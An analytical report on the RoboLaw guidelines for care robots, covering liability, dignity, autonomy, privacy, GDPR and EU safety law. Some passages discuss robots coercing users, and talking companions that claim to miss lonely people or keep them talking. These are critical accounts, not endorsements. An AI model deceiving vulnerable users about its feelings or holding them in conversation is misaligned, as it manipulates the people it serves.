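# Care robots for elderly and disabled people in the RoboLaw guidelines

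## What the RoboLaw case study covers and how it was made

A care robot assists, monitors or keeps company with elderly, disabled or otherwise vulnerable people, at home or in an institution. It may fetch a glass of water, remind someone to take a pill, help with bathing, or carry a camera that lets a nurse or relative check on them. Between 2012 and 2014, a European research project called RoboLaw worked out how the law should treat care robots and three other kinds of robot. The project published its recommendations to European lawmakers as the *Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*. Its care-robot chapter covers robots for elderly and disabled people.

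The project cost €1.9 million, of which the European Commission paid €1.4 million, according to an Economist article excerpted in Robohub's *Robot jurisprudence* (2014). The Commission's share came from the Seventh Framework Programme, the EU's research budget at the time. Erica Palmerini, a professor of private law at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, coordinated the project. Its partners included Tilburg University's institute for law and technology, the Humboldt University in Berlin and LMU Munich. The consortium released the Guidelines on 22 September 2014 and presented them two days later at a workshop of the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. Palmerini and Andrea Bertolini, a colleague at Sant'Anna, wrote a separate paper for the workshop, "Regulating Robotics: a Challenge for Europe", which Parliament printed in the collection *Upcoming issues of EU law* (Heusel,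 Ballesteros and colleagues, 2014).

The four RoboLaw case studies cover automated cars, surgical robots, prostheses and care robots. Tilburg handled the study on cars, Sant'Anna and LMU shared the one on surgical robots, and Sant'Anna handled those on prostheses and care robots. Bertolini and Palmerini cite the care-robot chapter under Luca Nocco's name for its treatment of liability and care insurance.

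This report's account of that chapter relies on three summaries. RoboLaw's *Final Report Summary* covers it in one paragraph, and Bertolini and Palmerini's paper discusses many of the same legal issues. The fullest summary is an Italian review, Marini and Aprea (2015), *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, in which Isabella Aprea summarizes the chapter's legal points in order and Luca Marini provides a critical introduction. Bertolini and Palmerini wrote for Parliament in their own names, so an argument that appears only in their paper is theirs and not necessarily Nocco's. This distinction matters for the central argument below.

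### Which machines count

Writers disagree about how broadly to define care robots. Pericle Salvini, who managed the RoboLaw project, discusses two definitions in a companion piece, Salvini (2015), *On Ethical, Legal and Social Issues of Care Robots*. The first, by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is common in ethics and covers any robot designed to support or provide care for people who are sick, disabled, young, elderly or otherwise vulnerable, whether in a home, a hospital or somewhere else. The second comes from ISO 13482, a safety standard for "personal care robots" that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2014. It covers robots that improve their users' quality of life, whatever the users' age or capability, and excludes medical applications.

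Neither definition covers everything the other does. A robot that does chores for a healthy thirty-year-old can be a personal care robot under ISO's definition, but it falls outside Vallor's because the user isn't vulnerable. Paro, the robotic seal that therapists use with dementia patients, clearly fits Vallor's definition, but whether it fits ISO's depends on whether its use counts as therapy or companionship.

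Whether a care robot counts as a medical device matters legally, because medical devices must meet a separate body of EU law, which in 2014 was Directive 93/42/EEC. As Aprea reports, the Guidelines accept that the directive's definition could cover a robot built to monitor a patient's health, but not a companion robot with cognitive abilities, such as one that reminds its user to take prescribed drugs. The Guidelines conclude that the existing legislation was a poor fit. That makes sense, because the ideal care robot Salvini describes would help with daily tasks, monitor its user's health and provide company, so one machine would have both medical and non-medical functions.

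The RoboLaw Guidelines take their example from Robot-Era, another project funded under the Seventh Framework Programme, which developed three robots that work as a relay. The first helps a person inside the home, and staff at a help centre or medical centre can take control of it in an emergency. The second belongs to the apartment building and carries goods between the other two. The third goes out into the street, finds a shop, buys goods and brings them back to the second. According to Aprea, the Guidelines go through these three robots when they discuss who is liable for harm.

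The example is a slightly odd choice because two of the three robots run errands, whereas the Final Report Summary also covers robots that give people food or medication and help them bathe. Mistakes in those tasks do the most harm, and people care most about who performs them. The errands are still legally interesting. A robot on the pavement can injure a stranger, and a robot in a shop has to buy something, although no legal system the project studied let a robot make a contract in its own right. Bertolini and Palmerini concede that the possible functions of care robots are too varied for a detailed analysis of the risks "at this stage", so their legal proposals for these robots are tentative.

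### How the researchers worked

Bertolini and Palmerini began by giving up on a general law of robots. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, and they found no definition of it that was useful in law. Dictionaries describe something that walks and talks, which leaves out most real robots. Autonomy is no better as a test, since some robots have none and a cash dispenser also operates unattended. They propose instead to classify robots by physical form, degree of autonomy, function, surroundings, and the way people interact with them, and to analyse each class separately.

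The RoboLaw guidelines take what they call a functional approach, in which the case for new rules should depend on a machine's effect on society and on fundamental rights. No technical feature justifies new rules by itself. For example, a robotic vacuum cleaner and a driverless car both run without supervision, but only the car needs a legislator's attention.

In *RoboLaw* (2014), an article for the website Robohub, Bertolini also argues that every robot is regulated from the moment it exists, because a judge who faces a claim must decide it under some law. For example, if someone invented a time machine tomorrow and its first traveller failed to return, the traveller's spouse could sue. Waiting to make new rules is therefore also a policy, and it affects what companies build. The useful question is how the present rules affect a particular kind of machine.

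Bertolini sets out the order in which each chapter of the Guidelines proceeds:

1. Engineers describe the technology, how it functions and what is holding it back.
2. An ethical analysis applies existing theories to that technology, identifies the issues and draws policy considerations from them.
3. A legal analysis establishes which rules already apply, asks whether the incentives they create are desirable, and looks for alternatives where they are not.
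4. The chapter ends in recommendations that a legislator could turn into rules for that kind of robot.

The order is sensible because it forces the lawyers to specify the machine before they say what is wrong with the law. It also means that the results go out of date along with the technical description, which dates from 2014.

According to the Final Report Summary, the project's researchers wanted the ethical analysis to be tied to specific situations and open to many participants, as an aid to democratic deliberation. They therefore chose not to start from one overall moral theory. They sent online questionnaires to many groups, including associations of carers and of disabled people, and held three meetings, in Reading, Munich and Pisa. The report lists insurers, car companies, "cyborg associations", trade unions and practitioners of robotic surgery as attending the Munich meeting, but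 no organisation of older people. This is thin consultation on care robots for a method that relies on hearing from those affected.

Bertolini says the group chose the four technologies for their novelty, likely social impact and relevance, and also based on its own engineers' expertise, which is why it left out drones and military robots.

Several members of the team later wrote the project's closing article, *Regulatory challenges of robotics* (Leenes, Palmerini and colleagues, 2017), which generalises from the case studies. It describes four dilemmas for regulators. The law has to keep up with technical change, and it has to leave room for innovation while protecting rights. It can endorse prevailing social norms or try to change them. When designers build rules into a machine, those rules may be effective without being legitimate. As remedies, the article points to the European framework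 of rights, responsible research and innovation, smart regulation, and soft law, meaning codes and guidelines without binding force. It is more abstract than the 2014 chapters and less useful for assessing a particular robot.

### The argument for favouring care robots

The RoboLaw guidelines suggest that the law might reasonably treat care robots more favourably than other products, based on an argument that starts from need.

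Europe's population is ageing. Salvini cites 172.6 million Europeans over sixty in 2013 and a projected 233.1 million in 2050, about a third of the population, while low birth rates limit the number of younger people who could look after them. Bertolini and Palmerini add that institutional care, paid for largely by social security and families, is not financially stable. The same reasoning appears in *Helpers for Helpers* (Weng and Pagallo, 2024), which begins from the claim that care robots can reduce the demand for staff in long-term care facilities.

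Bertolini and Palmerini use fundamental rights both to set limits on robots and to identify which technologies are worth having. If a robot would damage dignity or privacy, and neither careful design nor information for users could prevent it, they think the responsible course is not to build it, and a ban or moratorium could back that up. They say a robot that helps people to enjoy their rights should get "a favourable regime" so that companies have a reason to develop it.

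The rights in question come partly from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers the elderly, the integration of people with disabilities, and access to healthcare. The more specific source is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (the Disability Convention), which the EU ratified in December 2010. Its Article 4(g) commits states to promote research into new technologies suitable for disabled people, including assistive devices, and to promote their availability and use, with priority for affordable ones. Article 19 protects independent living, the right to choose where and how to live and to take part in the community. These commitments, and the growing need for such technology given the shortage of carers, suggest that the law may favour it, for instance through special rules on liability.

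In the section on prostheses in their paper for Parliament, Bertolini and Palmerini write that Article 4(g) "may be understood as requiring" a legal framework favourable to robotic prostheses, including alternative liability rules. Bertolini's Robohub article also ties Article 4 to prostheses. The paper's discussion of care robots does not mention Article 4(g). It cites Article 19 in support of a narrower proposal, that long-term care insurance should pay for buying or leasing a robot. It also cites Articles 31 to 40 for this proposal, but they offer little support because they deal with statistics, international cooperation and the monitoring of the treaty.

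Neither Aprea's review nor the Final Report Summary attributes an Article 4(g) argument to the care-robot chapter. The Final Report Summary does argue generally for legislation that promotes innovation in healthcare robots, including care robots, on the grounds of ageing, the expected shortage of carers, the social inclusion of vulnerable people and the Charter's right to healthcare. So the project held that care robots may deserve favourable rules. The claim that the Disability Convention requires such rules for care robots is an extension and should not be attributed to Nocco.

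The wording of Article 4(g) helps justify the extension, since it mentions assistive technologies in general, not artificial limbs in particular. But I see two difficulties that prostheses mostly avoid. First, the Convention protects people with disabilities, and old age is not a disability, as Salvini points out. Many frail older people will qualify because of an impairment, but the case is much weaker for a robot sold to keep a healthy eighty-year-old company. Second, a prosthesis restores a function, but a care robot doesn't always support independent living in the sense of Article 19. It does if it lets someone stay at home who would otherwise have to leave, but not if it replaces the human visitors who connected that person to the community.

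A shortage of carers is a reason to act, but robots are only one option. Salvini, who does not oppose the technology, points to another, which is better pay and conditions for care workers and equal rights for the migrants among them. The demographic figures do not show that robots are a better response than higher wages. The argument shows that the law may encourage care robots, but not that a care authority with a limited budget should buy them.

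Marini also criticises more broadly the EU institutions that funded this work, writing that their interest in robotics shows that they fear legal rules would slow down research and the commercial use of its results. Marini calls this an ostrich policy, one that looks only at the favourable side of a situation, and sees it also in the EU's handling of biotechnology, neuroscience and human enhancement. European law still treats robots as ordinary products, regardless of their distinctive features.

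This description of RoboLaw is only partly fair. The project's Final Report Summary acknowledges that care robots may isolate people, make them dependent on devices and injure their dignity, and the researchers wanted legislation. Bertolini even argues that inaction by lawmakers helps opponents of robotics, because the existing liability rules discourage companies from building the machines. Marini's supporting evidence is also uneven. Marini cites a 2015 experiment in which a small humanoid robot solved a logic puzzle, and takes it as a demonstration of self-awareness with a bearing on legal personality, but solving a puzzle does not demonstrate self-awareness.

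The complaint is stronger as a point about incentives. The Commission paid for Robot-Era's machines and for most of RoboLaw, which advised on how to regulate them. Sant'Anna, which wrote the care-robot chapter, later took part in RAMCIP, an EU-funded project begun in 2015 to build a home robot for older people with mild cognitive impairment. These ties are a reason to check the chapter's optimism about benefits against evidence from people who have lived with the robots, though they don't make the chapter wrong.

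## Judging whether a care robot serves the person

According to Aprea's summary of the care-robot chapter, in *Le Guidelines on Regulating Robotics*, a frail person who loses human contact to a robot may also lose control over their own life, and may even suffer "reification", meaning that others come to treat them as a thing. Bertolini and Palmerini, in *Regulating Robotics* (2014), add a concern about how assistant robots affect older people's emotions and identity. Salvini's survey collects the arguments behind these worries from philosophers, psychologists and care researchers. The arguments concern dignity, autonomy, deception and the replacement of human carers.

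Ethicists have proposed several frameworks for judging care robots. Salvini also repeats a warning from Aimee van Wynsberghe, who writes on care robot design, that the choice of framework matters less than whether anyone applies it to a particular user, place and task. The history of one feeding device illustrates her point.

### Dignity

Bestic is a robotic arm with a spoon at the end. The user presses a button to choose a part of the plate, and the arm picks up food from there. Stina Nylander and colleagues describe how it changed meals for Carl, a disabled man who used it for a time. Carl could eat with his wife without her feeding him and without an assistant in the room, so the couple could talk privately. The researchers say that Carl still needs his assistant but has a more private and independent meal. The ethicists Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson argue more generally that having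 to ask for help is itself frustrating and awkward, and that a robot can spare people that.

Giving embarrassing tasks to a robot can also take away company, since these tasks often bring someone to the person's home. Someone who helps with a bath also talks, and for a person who lives alone that may be most of the day's conversation. Bertolini and Arian (2020), in *Do robots care?*, therefore call the feeding arm empowering only if it does not isolate the user. The arm leaves a carer at the table free to talk, but they think it may violate the user's dignity if the user has to eat alone.

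Bertolini and Arian also cite a less successful experience with Bestic, among people with intellectual disabilities. The users could decide how often food reached their mouths, but their assistants saw no gain in self-determination in everyday life, and the arm handled some foods badly. The users eventually chose to stop using it. Bertolini and Arian wonder whether long meals without company had put them off. These are two small cases and the users had different impairments, so the comparison proves little. Still, Carl had someone he wanted to eat with, and the robot let him do so without a third person he would have preferred not to have there.

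Care staff would probably not have picked Carl's robot for him. *‘Carebots’ and the care crisis* (Florek, 2023), a report for the European public service unions, cites a 2018 review in which health and care workers mostly liked robots that monitor vital signs or give medicine reminders, and were most negative about robots that feed or wash people. Conversely, the philosopher Jennifer Parks points out that carers may welcome a lifting machine because it spares their backs, while the older person in the sling finds it unacceptable. When Arjanna van der Plas and colleagues asked people what they needed help with, a carer named dehydration, because some people cannot lift a cup, and a person receiving care named putting on shoes.

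Whoever decides whether to supply a care robot should first ask the user which tasks they would rather do without a human helper. The user should control the pace and be able to send the robot away and get a human instead. After a few weeks, someone should also check who is in the room at mealtimes and whether the user still wants the device. The second group of Bestic users gave theirs up, which a first demonstration would not have revealed.

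### Autonomy

The main promise of care robots is that people can live at home longer. Most people want to stay at home, and the right to independent living protects that choice. Salvini cites Tracy Mitzner and colleagues, who point to studies linking moves from home into assisted living with depression and suicide among older adults. This is a weaker argument for the robots, because people usually move when their health has got worse or a spouse has died. Either could cause the depression, so a robot that delays the move may not prevent it.

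Too much help can undermine the same independence, because people may lose the ability to do things that a robot always does for them. The designers of RAMCIP, the home robot for people with mild cognitive impairment, wanted it to help with household tasks and also prompt users to keep exercising their mental and physical skills. Such a robot is harder to build and slower to use than one that only does the tasks, so a buyer who measures success by tasks completed will choose the wrong one.

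Restraint is the more serious worry. A robot that watches over someone with dementia will sometimes have to stop them from doing something dangerous. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who wrote an early and influential paper on robots in elder care, fear that this could become "a slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics", in which the machine restricts people when there is no real danger. Salvini noted in 2015 that the robots of the time could only talk to their users, but expected later ones to be better able to coerce them.

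Roger Orpwood and colleagues found a partial answer when they equipped a smart home for a man with dementia. The cooker and taps turned themselves off if he left them on, but he could override them. An override protects a forgetful person's freedom quite well, but it works less well for someone who no longer understands the danger. The Sharkeys suggest that how much control a user has over a robot should depend on the user's state of mind. Somebody then has to assess that state of mind, and reassess it as the illness progresses, and the supplier should be able to say who will do this.

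*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) followed Japanese homes over time and found that those which adopted robots used restraints less and had fewer residents with pressure ulcers. This counts against the crudest version of the Sharkeys' fear. Staff have less reason to keep a resident in bed by force if sensors alert them when the resident gets up. But an alarm that brings a nurse every time someone stands up also restricts that person, and a count of restraints would not include it.

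In a research brief on the same study, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston also report that robots which help residents move about were associated with more falls. Some of those falls may be unavoidable if residents are to walk at all, and a resident might reasonably accept the risk to get to the toilet alone. But the decision belongs to the resident, who can make it only if the home admits that more independence may mean less safety.

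### Deception and attachment

PARO, the robotic seal, senses touch and sound. It moves its head and flippers, coos, and displays states such as happiness or sleepiness. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that it is wrong to rely on machines like this for comfort. He claims that people must "systematically delude themselves" about their relation with a robot pet to benefit significantly from it. He says this delusion requires a deplorable kind of sentimentality and breaches a weak duty we owe ourselves to see the world accurately.

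The argument holds only if the benefit requires a false belief, which is doubtful. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass found that healthy people behave socially towards computers, and presumably few of them think the computer is alive. The duty to see the world accurately also applies poorly to the people who use PARO most. Someone with advanced dementia who mistakes the seal for an animal is not neglecting that duty, because they are no longer able to fulfil it.

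For these users, the moral question becomes one about the conduct of whoever gives them the seal. Borenstein and Pearson reply that if nobody intends to deceive or neglect patients, a patient's mistaken belief does not necessarily show disrespect. That seems right for a nurse who answers truthfully when a resident asks what the seal is, but it is less convincing for the seal's design. As Bertolini and Arian explain, PARO's makers chose a baby seal because few people know how one behaves, so users expect less and the imitation is easier to believe. Even if the makers did not want to deceive anyone, they wanted the imitation to be plausible.

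The psychologist Sherry Turkle raises a concern that applies as much to users who know exactly what the robot is as to those who are confused about it. Unlike a doll, which does nothing until its owner plays with it, a robot that demands attention triggers our natural responses, so we engage with it less voluntarily and find it harder to step back. This seems a better objection than Sparrow's because it does not require anyone to hold a false belief.

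Bertolini and Arian take the strictest position. They define care as a relationship with an emotional side. They argue that robots have no emotions and so can only simulate care, and that the simulation draws users into a delusion that violates human dignity. They regard dignity as an objective legal principle, so the user's informed consent does not make the violation acceptable. They cite a French case in which the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled against a dwarf-tossing contest even though the man being thrown had freely agreed to it. Bertolini, a member of the RoboLaw team, wrote this part of the paper.

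The conclusion is too strong. Their definition implies that a robot cannot care, but not that everyone who enjoys its company is deluded. A widow who knows that her robot is a machine and likes talking to it has made no mistake. The French case is also a poor parallel, because spectators there used a man as a projectile, while nobody uses the widow as an object. Forbidding her the robot to protect her dignity would override a competent adult's choice about her own home. The argument is stronger when the user cannot tell what the robot is, but such a user could not have consented to it anyway.

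How much users would lose under a ban depends on how much the robots help them. *How do "robopets" impact the health and well‐being of residents*, a 2019 review of robot pets in care homes, combines two trials in which residents with dementia received either PARO or usual care. PARO reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.61), which is a small effect and might be tiny. Four studies of depression together showed no benefit, with an estimate of 0.09 in the direction of more depression (interval −0.21 to 0.39). *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a 2023 review, is more encouraging and lists studies in which PARO improved mood, loneliness or quality of life, but a list of positive studies is weaker evidence than a pooled estimate.

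Comparing a robot with usual care also favours the robot, because any new object brings attention and novelty. A plush toy is a fairer comparison. The 2019 review includes a pilot study in which residents tried both a robotic cat and a plush one, with no significant effect on agitation. Florek reports three studies, from Australia, Japan and Denmark, that found no difference between PARO and a soft toy, or between PARO switched on and off. Small studies can miss real differences, so the electronics may still help, but buyers lack good evidence for choosing PARO, at about €6,000, over a soft toy or the €100 robotic pets that British care homes began to try in 2023.

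These results matter for ethics as well as the budget. If a soft toy comforts people as well as a robot does, the features that worry Sparrow and Turkle add risk without benefit, and no one needs to decide whether a benefit would have justified the deception.

*Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*, a review of technologies for dementia, describes a ten-week study in which residents with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation benefited more from PARO. If the benefit depended on delusion, the most confused residents would probably benefit most. A single study of mood and engagement cannot establish what the residents believed, but it is slight evidence against Sparrow's view. It also suggests that homes should not reserve PARO for their most agitated residents.

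*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* tested the robot without a therapist. The researchers randomly assigned six group homes to offer PARO once or three times a week for a month, and measured 85 people with dementia. Carers' burden scores fell by 3.29 points in the homes that used it three times a week (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 6.26). The difference in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to the small sample and call the improvement clinically meaningful, but the trial had no plush toy for comparison, so it cannot show that the robot was responsible. The clearest gain was for carers, whose convenience Borenstein and Pearson regard as an acceptable side effect of a robot but warn against making the main reason to use one.

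None of this evidence transfers easily to a companion that talks. Jibo, a talking home robot that its developers promoted as "your new best friend", did not work as they had hoped. Bertolini and Arian put the failure down to technical limits that progress would remove, and language models have since removed the conversational ones. A talking companion makes the moral problem harder because it can tell a lonely person that it missed them, whereas PARO never says that it feels anything. A company that built a machine to talk like that would find it difficult to use Borenstein and Pearson's defence that nobody intended to deceive. A buyer should find out what the companion answers when someone asks whether it cares about them, and whether it tries to keep users talking when they want to stop. A useful trial would compare the companion with regular phone calls from a person, and would measure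 both loneliness and the number of visits from family and friends.

### Replacement of human care

Salvini separates the fear that robots will take over carers' work from the fear that relatives who can look in through a robot's camera will stop visiting. Salvini thinks nobody still wants to build robots to replace human carers, and quotes a European robotics research agenda, according to which robots should support carers rather than replace them.

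Parks predicts that if technology spreads through elder care, institutions will employ far fewer people and residents will have even less human contact than they do now, whatever roboticists want. Even simple machines could have this effect, since a robot that only vacuums the floor still replaces a visit from the cleaner.

Many Europeans seem to have shared the fear. In a survey for the European Commission that Salvini cites, only 4% thought robots should be used in the care of children, elderly people or disabled people, and 60% wanted to ban them from it. The survey is more than a decade old and grouped children with adults who can decide for themselves, so it is a poor guide to what older people want today. Florek cites a later survey of 3,800 Finnish care workers, run with the help of two unions, in which 64.5% found the use of robots incompatible with their personal values.

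The best test of Parks's prediction comes from Japan, where nursing homes adopted robots early. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) uses a national survey from 2017. Homes that buy robots may differ from those that don't, perhaps because they have better managers, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in subsidies between prefectures. Some prefectures paid part of the price of a robot, typically half, up to about $1,000, and they planned to subsidise different numbers of robots. This made robots cheaper in some places for reasons that had little to do with any particular home.

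*Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, a summary from Shorenstein APARC, the Stanford centre behind the research, reports results from about 860 care homes. Adopting robots led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and about 26% more staff overall, and the homes had less trouble keeping staff. All the growth was in non-regular jobs, which are flexible and often part-time.

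Parks predicted a fall, so this is evidence against the prediction, at least for Japan in 2017. But an increase of 26% is surprisingly large for such cheap devices. The subsidies came from a fund that prefectures could also spend on other improvements to long-term care. If the prefectures that favoured robots also spent the rest differently, the estimated effect of the robots would include the effect of that other spending. The researchers answer that prefectures with and without subsidies looked similar beforehand. They also make a more cautious claim about quality than the title of the Stanford summary does, writing that robots "may not be detrimental" to care and that more research would be valuable.

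Conditions in Japan limit how far the study's findings apply to other countries. Japanese law sets minimum staffing ratios and requires the homes in the study to be non-profit, and care workers are scarce. A manager could not have replaced most of the staff with robots even if the robots had been good enough. Parks's fear is about places without minimum staffing ratios, so the study cannot test it.

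The type of job matters as well. Having more part-time staff does not necessarily mean more hours of care, and a resident with dementia may do better with a few caregivers they know than with many new ones. Florek, writing about an earlier version of the study, reports that regular employees' wages were 22% lower in homes with robots, and that monitoring robots let homes put fewer workers on night shifts. These points are fair, although the unions that commissioned Florek's report have an obvious interest in them.

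Researchers also disagree about how care robots change what staff do with their time. Lee and colleagues found that as robots took on particular tasks, care workers shifted to "human touch" tasks. According to Florek, James Wright, an ethnographer who did fieldwork in Japanese elder care, found that workers instead spent their time supervising and looking after the machines, which left less room for social and emotional care. Both may be right about different robots. Lee and colleagues' employment results were strongest for monitoring robots, and a bed sensor needs much less tending than a machine that staff have to fetch, operate and put away. An authority should therefore ask for a trial on its own wards and have someone record how the staff spend their shifts.

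Salvini's answer borrows a distinction from the political theorist Joan Tronto. Caring for someone means helping with physical or mental impairments, while caring about someone means giving love, attention and company. In Salvini's view, robots can do some of the caring for but should leave the caring about to people. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) explains that Tronto's scheme is more complicated. For Tronto, "caring about" means noticing that someone has a need. Then someone takes responsibility for it, someone does the work, and the person cared for responds. Tronto later added another phase, "caring with", for the trust and solidarity of citizens who look after one another.

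The longer version is more useful for judging a robot. A fall sensor can help notice a need, a task that Salvini's version seems to reserve for humans, and a feeding arm can do some of the work, but neither can take responsibility. If the sensor sends its alert to a night shift with too few people to answer it, the need goes unmet however well the device works. The recipient's response is also part of the care, so an assessment that covers only tasks and costs is incomplete.

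Bertolini and Arian propose judging robots that assist or monitor by the purpose they are used for. They accept these robots in general, but argue that using them to eliminate or radically cut human care, mainly to save money, would violate the user's dignity and so be unlawful. This legal test would be hard to apply, because every authority that buys robots considers its budget and few will admit that saving money was the main reason. The time each resident spends with staff is easier to check than the buyer's motives, so a contract for care robots could require the provider to record that time before the robots arrive and keep it from falling afterwards.

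## Protecting privacy and safety at home and in institutions

A care robot has to sense people to help them, so it collects data whenever it is working. Salvini lists physiological readings and the user's preferences, habits and wishes, and many care robots also have cameras and other recording devices. After a month, the stored data could show when someone sleeps, how often they go to the toilet and who visits them.

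Care robots also collect data about people other than the user. Aprea reports that the Guidelines foresee robots that interact with the user's family and put the user in touch with others, and that they call for rules to protect the data of everyone who deals with the robot. That includes a daughter on a video call and a home carer whose arrival and departure times the robot can record. Amanda and Noel Sharkey see a benefit in robots that could check whether carers respect the rights of the people they look after, but for the carer this is surveillance at work. *Robotic Technologies and Fundamental Rights* (Koops, Di Carlo, Nocco and colleagues, 2013), a companion paper to the Guidelines, notes that Italy prohibits equipment for the remote surveillance of workers. It concludes that industrial robots there should not have monitoring as their specific aim. A nursing home is also a workplace,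 so the same limit ought to apply to care robots.

Robots can also protect privacy. Koops and colleagues give the example of a robot that lifts people, so that a spouse does not have to see them in an embarrassing position. This benefit is lost if the robot films the scene and a technician can watch it.

### Who answers for the data

EU data protection law places most duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. RoboLaw's final report says the controller will probably be the robot's owner in many cases, and that owners will usually have little trouble complying. These predictions come from the report's summary of an earlier legal survey, not from its chapter on care robots.

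The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household purposes, as the 1995 directive did. A retired man who buys a robot for his own kitchen therefore has no GDPR duties for what it films there. The exemption does not cover companies. If the maker keeps the video on its servers and uses it to improve the product, the maker is a controller, and so is a care agency that watches the feed for its own purposes. But if the robot stores all its data in the house, there may be no controller at all. This is the safest arrangement for the user, although it leaves a visiting carer who objects to the filming with nobody to complain to under the GDPR. How the regulation applies to household robots is uncertain, and *Applicability of the GDPR on Personal Household Robots* (Gültekin Várkonyi, 2021) is devoted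 to the question.

The household exemption also does not cover filming in public spaces. In the *Ryneš* case of 2014, the EU's Court of Justice held that a family's use of a security camera was not a purely household activity, because the camera also filmed the public footpath. Robot-Era's outdoor robot, which goes shopping, would probably bring its operator under the GDPR for the same reason.

A nursing home that chooses to use a care robot is the controller, while a supplier that only hosts the data is its "processor" and works under a written contract. The home must tell residents, visitors and staff what the robot records, keep no more data than it needs, and secure that data. It must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also assess the impact on data protection before using the robot if the risk is likely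 to be high, which it almost certainly is when sensors track the health of frail residents.

RoboLaw's final report acknowledges that it will sometimes be unclear on whose behalf a robot processes data, and for what purpose. Talking robots have made this harder to determine, since the manufacturer may pass everything the user says to another company that runs the language model. Salvini warned in 2015 that such recordings would have commercial appeal. A care home that does not want its residents' conversations used to train future products should forbid this in the contract.

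### Consent when the user has dementia

Health data get extra protection under the GDPR, and explicit consent is only one of the grounds for using them. A nursing home can instead rely on the need to provide health or social care, as long as the people who handle the data owe a duty of confidentiality. It therefore does not have to ask a resident with advanced dementia to sign a form she cannot understand, but this legal ground does not mean that she agrees to live with a camera.

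Families often decide for a person who can no longer express her will. Koops and colleagues point out that relatives may consent to something she would have refused. Relatives also have their own interest in a camera, because it gives them peace of mind. The GDPR leaves it to national law to determine who may consent for an adult who lacks capacity. Article 12 of the Disability Convention is more helpful, since it requires safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". Someone should ask her about cameras early in the illness and write down the answer. Later, if she covers the lens or becomes distressed when the robot comes in, staff should treat this as a refusal.

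Even valid consent can become inadequate over time. The Sharkeys observe that a person with Alzheimer's disease would probably forget about the robot, and would then say and do things believing they were alone. A care home should not rely on the consent of its staff either, because although they know about the camera, employees can rarely refuse an employer freely.

### Privacy by design

The Sharkeys propose that a robot should do the equivalent of knocking and wait for an invitation before it enters a room, make its presence noticeable at all times, and show clearly when it is recording. RoboLaw's final report adds encryption, limits on who can open the data, and screens for user consent. In 2014 these measures were largely recommendations. Article 25 of the GDPR has since made data protection by design a legal duty for controllers, though not for manufacturers as such. A buyer who is a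 controller therefore has to choose a robot that makes compliance possible.

Protections that work without the user's attention are better for people with dementia, who may not remember what a knock or a red light means. Koops and colleagues cite research by Elizabeth Broadbent and others in support of robots that assess a person's movements without transmitting any images. Another option is to have no camera in the bathroom. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, who study socially assistive robots, suggest separating confidential from ordinary information, but doubt that a robot could tell them apart. Language models can now make a fair attempt at this, but they have to process the conversation first, so the method protects privacy only if the processing happens inside the robot.

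Poor security is also a physical danger. Tamara Denning and colleagues, cited by Koops and colleagues, describe how an attacker could make a robot trip an unsteady person or play noises that confuse someone with dementia. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, makers of most connected products have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026. The Act's main requirements, including security updates, apply only from December 2027. Until then, a buyer should get a written promise of updates for as long as the robot is likely to stay in use.

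### Safety outside the factory

Safety rules for robots originated in factories, and RoboLaw's final report explains why they do not suit homes. Factories are orderly and robot users there have training, so safety depends mainly on whether the machine works properly. In a home, people without training use the robot for many different jobs among rugs, pets and grandchildren. A robot can work exactly as its designers intended and still knock over someone who steps backwards into it. The legal scholar Fosch Villaronga similarly complains that safety legislation in general was written mostly for machines that operate in isolation.

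Tracy Mitzner and colleagues note that nursing homes have wide corridors, which make it easier for a robot to find its way. There are also usually staff nearby who know how to stop it. As an employer, the home must give its workers safe equipment and teach them to use it. In a private house, the user may be alone with the robot. Bertolini and Palmerini worry that an impaired user could not properly control a partly autonomous robot that did something unexpected, and they want stricter standards for healthcare robots than for products in general use. The concern is most serious for people who live alone, whom care robots are supposed to help stay at home.

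Medical-device law might have supplied stricter rules, but the Guidelines treated companion robots as outside its scope because they have cognitive abilities. This reasoning, as Aprea reports it, is doubtful, because the 1993 directive covered products with a medical purpose regardless of their cognitive abilities. The directive's definition also included devices that compensate for an injury or handicap, although Aprea's quotation omits that part. A feeding arm for a disabled person might therefore have qualified.

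The gap remains under the current Medical Devices Regulation. The maker's stated purpose still decides whether a product is a medical device, and software for lifestyle or well-being does not count as one. A company can therefore sell the same machine as a health monitor or as a friendly helper and face different rules. The helper must still be safe under other laws, but its maker avoids the clinical evaluation, in which a medical-device maker must produce evidence that the product works as claimed and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This is significant for companion robots because their benefits have been small or uncertain in trials so far.

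### One robot under four sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a wheeled robot that fetches cups, talks through a language model, reminds its owner to take pills and calls a relative after a fall. In December 2026 its position is roughly this:

| EU law | Does it cover this robot? | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Devices Regulation | Probably not, unless the maker claims a medical purpose such as monitoring a heart condition | In application since 26 May 2021; some older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 |
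| Machinery rules | Probably, because it has powered moving parts | The 2006 directive applies until the Machinery Regulation replaces it on 20 January 2027 |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Yes, for risks to consumers that more specific laws leave out | In application since 13 December 2024 |
| AI Act | Yes, but the strictest duties may not reach it | Bans since 2 February 2025; duty to disclose that users are dealing with an AI since 2 August 2026; duties for high-risk AI in products still to come |

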